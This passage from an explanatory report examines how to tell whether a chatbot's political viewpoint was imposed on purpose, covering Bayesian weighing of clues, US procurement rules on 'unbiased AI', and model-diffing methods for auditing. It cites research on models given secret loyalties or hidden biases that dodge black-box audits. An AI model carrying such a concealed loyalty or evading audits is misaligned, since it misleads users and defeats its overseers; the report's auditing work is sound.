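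Side effects of training data are harder to distinguish from intended changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied small models that had become harmful more generally after training on risky financial advice. A developer who collected such advice to make a bolder investment assistant could get this result without wanting it. But the effects of a deliberately slanted dataset can also spread to other subjects, so a broad shift doesn't prove that the change was accidental. The company could retrain an earlier version of the model without the suspected examples to test whether they caused the shift. Their purpose would appear only in the brief or in the messages of the people who commissioned the data.

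xAI attributed the incidents of February and May 2025 to employees acting alone. An employee who acts alone may still have imposed a viewpoint on purpose, so this explanation concerns who was responsible. At first, users see the same answers whether the owner ordered the edit or a junior engineer made it without approval. Whether the company keeps the edit once people notice is a clue, but quick removal is only weak evidence that the edit was unauthorised, because a company that had approved it might also withdraw it after bad publicity. The record of who approved the edit is much better evidence.

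These explanations can also combine. An employee might add a line to please the owner, and the line might affect subjects neither of them had considered.

### Combining the clues

Bayes' rule gives a way to add up evidence when no single clue settles the matter. The tester starts with prior odds, which compare how likely the viewpoint is to be imposed or unintended before considering the clues. Each clue then has a *likelihood ratio*:

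likelihood ratio = P(clue if imposed) / P(clue if not imposed)

If the clues are independent, the tester multiplies the prior odds by every ratio.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one in ten shifts of this kind is imposed, which gives prior odds of 1 to 9. The tester finds three clues:

| Clue | If imposed | If not imposed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app has shifted but the API, tested without search, has not | 60% | 30% | 2 |
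| The owner complained publicly about the old answers in the week before | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| The new answers match the owner's stated position | 80% | 40% | 2 |

The result is

1/9 × 2 × 10 × 2 = 40/9 ≈ 4.4

or odds of about 4.4 to 1, which is a probability of 82%.

This multiplication assumes that the clues are independent within each column. All three would then appear together in 24% of imposed shifts (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8) and 0.6% of unintended ones (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.4), a ratio of 40.

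But one event can produce all three clues without anyone editing the product. Suppose the owner's complaint spreads widely online. The app's search tool finds posts that repeat it, and the chatbot's answers move towards the owner's view. The API has no search, so its answers stay the same. If events like this cause 4% of unintended shifts, each clue on its own can still be as common as the table shows, but all three appear together in about 4.1% of unintended shifts instead of 0.6%. The combined ratio then falls from 40 to about 5.9, and the odds that the viewpoint was imposed fall to about 0.65 to 1, a probability of 39%.

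The three clues may also overlap among imposed shifts, because an owner who complains and then orders a fix would produce all of them. They would appear together in at most 50% of imposed shifts, because the rarest clue appears in only 50%. Even then, the odds of imposition would be about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 58%, far below the original 82%.

The calculation also shows that the next check should be to turn off search in the app. If search results caused the shift, it should disappear, whereas a shift caused by an instruction in the system prompt should remain. Another clue from the owner's public posts would add little, because it probably wouldn't be independent of the clues already counted.

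The prior also has a large effect. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, even three independent clues would give odds of only 0.4 to 1. A company's record is a reasonable basis for the prior, so someone testing a chatbot whose operator has previously inserted political instructions should start with a higher prior than someone testing one whose operator has no such history.

A document can outweigh all of this evidence. Suppose the tester finds an archived system prompt that tells the chatbot to take the owner's position, and that such an instruction is 100 times as likely to turn up if the viewpoint was imposed on purpose as if it wasn't. The odds that it was imposed on purpose would rise from 0.65:1 to 65:1.

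### Published prompts and specifications

When a company publishes its system prompt, outsiders can read the exact instructions and, if the company keeps a history, see the date of each edit. An incomplete history can provide evidence that a viewpoint was imposed on purpose, but it can't rule this out, because the relevant instruction may be missing.

Neumann and colleagues point out that developers can have legitimate reasons to keep a prompt confidential, such as protecting proprietary methods and making safety rules harder to get around. They also observe that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their prompts do. A reader of a published prompt may therefore know what the developer told the model without knowing whether the developer expected the prompt's effect on the model's answers.

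A published specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, states how the company wants its chatbot to behave. If the rules require balance on abortion and the chatbot consistently favours one side, the company has either failed to follow its own rules or is following others that it hasn't published. A specification also lets readers tell open policies from hidden ones. If a company announces that its chatbot will condemn Nazism, it has imposed that viewpoint on purpose, but users can find out about the policy and judge it.

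### US procurement rules on "unbiased AI"

US government purchasing rules now make this distinction between open and hidden viewpoints. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second principle, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

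The rule therefore depends on intent and concealment. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. But the order's idea of ideology is contestable. The only dogma it names as an example is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under that heading. Two officials could read the same system prompt and disagree about whether it contains an ideological judgment.

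The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies that December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). The instructions set a required minimum level of disclosure and an optional extra level.

| Level | Documents |
|---|---|
| Agencies must request | Acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards; user guides; a way for users to report outputs that break the principles |
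| Agencies may also request | System prompts; training steps that affect factual accuracy; content filters; results and methods of bias tests; changes made by resellers; changes made to comply with foreign regulations |

Cards, in which developers summarize a model's training, risks and test results, would seldom reveal an imposed viewpoint, and an agency can meet the minimum requirements without seeing the system prompt. Neither the minimum nor the higher level specifically mentions rating guidelines or the briefs for training examples, although the item on training steps may be broad enough to cover some of them.

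Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy, for example, implemented the guidance in May with *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (DOE, 2026). The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors can evaluate themselves, that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable, and that nobody has to disclose data sources. To show how little a card may contain, she notes that Grok 4.1's doesn't include the word "bias". Her organisation was in a coalition that told OMB that Grok violates the order, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. This suggests that enforcement may depend on the vendor.

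The rules changed again in autumn 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a standard contract clause for language models. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause drops most references to "unbiased AI principles", along with an earlier draft's ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time.

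The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the clause also covers document and productivity tools built on language models, and that a formal rulemaking will follow. Will (2026) explains in *'Hallelujah'* that the executive order still binds agencies and that contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the principles.

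Procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman told Will that the earlier requirement was unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could label almost anything they disliked "ideological". If they did, the government could use a rule against imposed viewpoints to promote its own views.

The most useful part of the clause for someone investigating a shift may be the requirement that a contractor tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias in the model's output. Such a notice would give investigators a date and an admission that the vendor knew about the effect. But the notices go to the government and cover only models it buys, so someone testing a consumer chatbot may never see one.

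### Comparing a model before and after training

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside tests can miss a loyalty that a model shows only under narrow conditions. An auditor with access to the model before and after a stage of training can look for what changed without having to guess which question would reveal it.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes one method. The researchers gave both versions of a model the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and recorded the activations in a middle layer. For each token position j, they averaged the difference:

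δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

The researchers then translated this difference into related words, or added it to the model's activations as the model generated text. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the related words included "cat" and "kitty", even though the texts had nothing to do with cats. The researchers gave an AI agent these results for 33 fine-tuned models and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

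These models were trained on very uniform data, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the examples removed most of the traces. A commercial chatbot trains on a much wider mixture, so a viewpoint hidden in a small part of it would probably be harder to find this way.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed a method that copes better with mixed data and doesn't need the activations. It uses only the raw scores that the two versions give to each possible next token. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

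Δᵥ(x) = score after fine-tuning − score before

The software lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position in a collection of ordinary texts, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. Suppose each list has 100 tokens and "border" appears on a third of the lists, even though the texts are about cooking and football. An auditor would then have good reason to look at the model's answers on immigration.

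The method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. On models with deliberately hidden biases, it identified more than a third of the biases without any questions aimed at them. This is a useful start, given that Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which teams searched for 52 hidden biases and some failed even after tens of hours of work.

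The boosted words can also reflect harmless features of the training data. One model had learned false facts about baking and code comments. When the software grouped the words that rose together, one group was about baking, another was about code, and a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how its training changed it. In two early demonstrations, the descriptions accurately reported hidden behaviours and summarised newly learned knowledge. The add-on works only with compatible models, and its descriptions would need checking against the model's answers.

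All three methods require something that companies seldom share. The executive order and OMB's guidance both advise agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Diff Mining could be a compromise, because a company could supply the token scores without releasing the weights. The auditor would still have to trust that the scores came from the right two versions. If the boosted words were related to immigration, the auditor could run a stance test to find the direction of the change, then request the brief for the training examples to check whether anyone had asked for that change.
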